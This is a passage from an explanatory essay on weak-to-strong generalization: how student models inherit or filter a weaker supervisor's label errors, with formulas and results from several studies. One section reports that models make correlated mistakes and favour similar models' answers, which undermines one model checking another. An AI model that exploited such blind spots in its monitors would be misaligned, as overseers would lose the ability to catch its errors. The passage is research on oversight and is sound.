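| All slips | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Half slips, half settled errors | 70% | 84% | 85% |
| All settled errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The vote helps only if the copies sample their answers, since at a temperature near zero all nine would give the same one. Pooling imitations of different people can help more, but then the system no longer imitates one person.

Copies of a single AI model can also fall into the same habits. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel on a research problem. Without separate instructions, the agents soon concentrated on a few kinds of idea. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, they explored more widely and made faster progress. The agents were not copies of a person. They could also read each other's findings, and this may have added to the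 convergence.

Using different models may not solve the problem either. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than chance would predict from their accuracy. The adjustment matters because two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models also gave higher marks to answers from models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A system in which one model checks another may therefore miss the errors that both make.

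### When a stronger model learns from a weaker one

If people train a model that is more capable than they are, their labels will contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to get a performance ceiling for comparison.

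They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the small supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, its student is right 70 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

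The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery on language tasks was about 25 per cent. It was usually only about 10 per cent for predicting which chatbot response people would prefer. The students could do better than their labels because they had already learned a lot from other text.

The students still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is only possible if they shared some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

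Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, *f* is the student's prediction, *f_w* is the supervisor's label, and *f̂* is the student's own prediction turned into a definite yes or no. The weight *α* rises during training, to 0.75 for the largest students. With this change, the median recovery in the case above rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

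They also tested how the pattern of the supervisor's errors affects the student. When they flipped labels at random, the student learned to ignore the errors and became much more accurate than its labels. When the errors came from a simple model that the student could easily reproduce, the student hardly improved on the labels. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, and the average recovery fell to 0.002. These results match the difference between slips and settled errors. The results also suggest that future models may copy more human mistakes than these students copied from small models, because future models may be very good at predicting people.

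### Which errors pass to the student

Later research examines in more detail when students inherit errors. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best, because a student may filter out one supervisor's errors and absorb another's. Weighting supervisors by their raw errors, without considering the student, can perform arbitrarily worse than the best weighting.

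*SIMIT* (2026), a study of vision-language models, measures whether wrong labels fall on the questions that the student already gets wrong. For right-or-wrong answers, the measure is the labels' error rate on those questions minus their error rate on the others. If 60 per cent of labels are wrong where the student is wrong and 10 per cent are wrong elsewhere, the result is 0.5. Label errors that coincide with the student's own failures reinforce those failures, while errors unrelated to the question do little harm even when fairly common.

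The number of labels matters too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a form of linear regression in which the student has the same capacity as its teacher. The student can outperform the teacher if it receives an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. It learns too little if it gets too few, and fits the teacher's noise if it gets too many. The paper cites a 2025 study by Dan Busbridge and colleagues in which language models showed a similar pattern, with the gain disappearing as the number of labels grew.

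These results conflict with the case for safe imitation. Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger the more closely a model imitates people, but a student model can outperform its supervisor only by imitating it imperfectly. Developers who want both safety and better performance would need a model that drops people's errors but keeps their restraint, and training on human labels alone does not distinguish the two.

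Filtering the labels can help a student drop errors. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to judge from a weak teacher's internal state whether its answer was right. They then trained students on only the answers that the network trusted most. In one test on general knowledge questions, a teacher with 1 billion parameters was right 43.1 per cent of the time. Its student had 13 billion parameters:

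| What the student learned from | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8% |
| The teacher's answers, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| The teacher's most trusted answers | 80.9% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% |

Filtering removed nearly all the disadvantage of having a weak teacher. But the network first had to learn from correct answers to similar questions, and filtering worked less well when the format of the task changed. Filtering also requires access to the teacher's internal state, which nobody has for a human teacher.

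Wen and colleagues tested AI agents on this problem. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap on a test of which chat responses people prefer. The nine agents recovered 97 per cent in five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 per cent, resembles Dawid and Skene's. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, then combines the label with the stronger model's own judgment, giving little weight to unreliable labels. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the score improved by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They think the larger model's own preferences, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

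That failure points to a limit of all methods that rely on the student's own knowledge. A language model trained on the family doctor's diagnoses might still recognise gout if its training data also included medical texts that contradict her rule. If those texts repeated the rule, the model would make the same mistake, and rewarding it for confidence in its own answers would only increase its confidence that the man had an infection.
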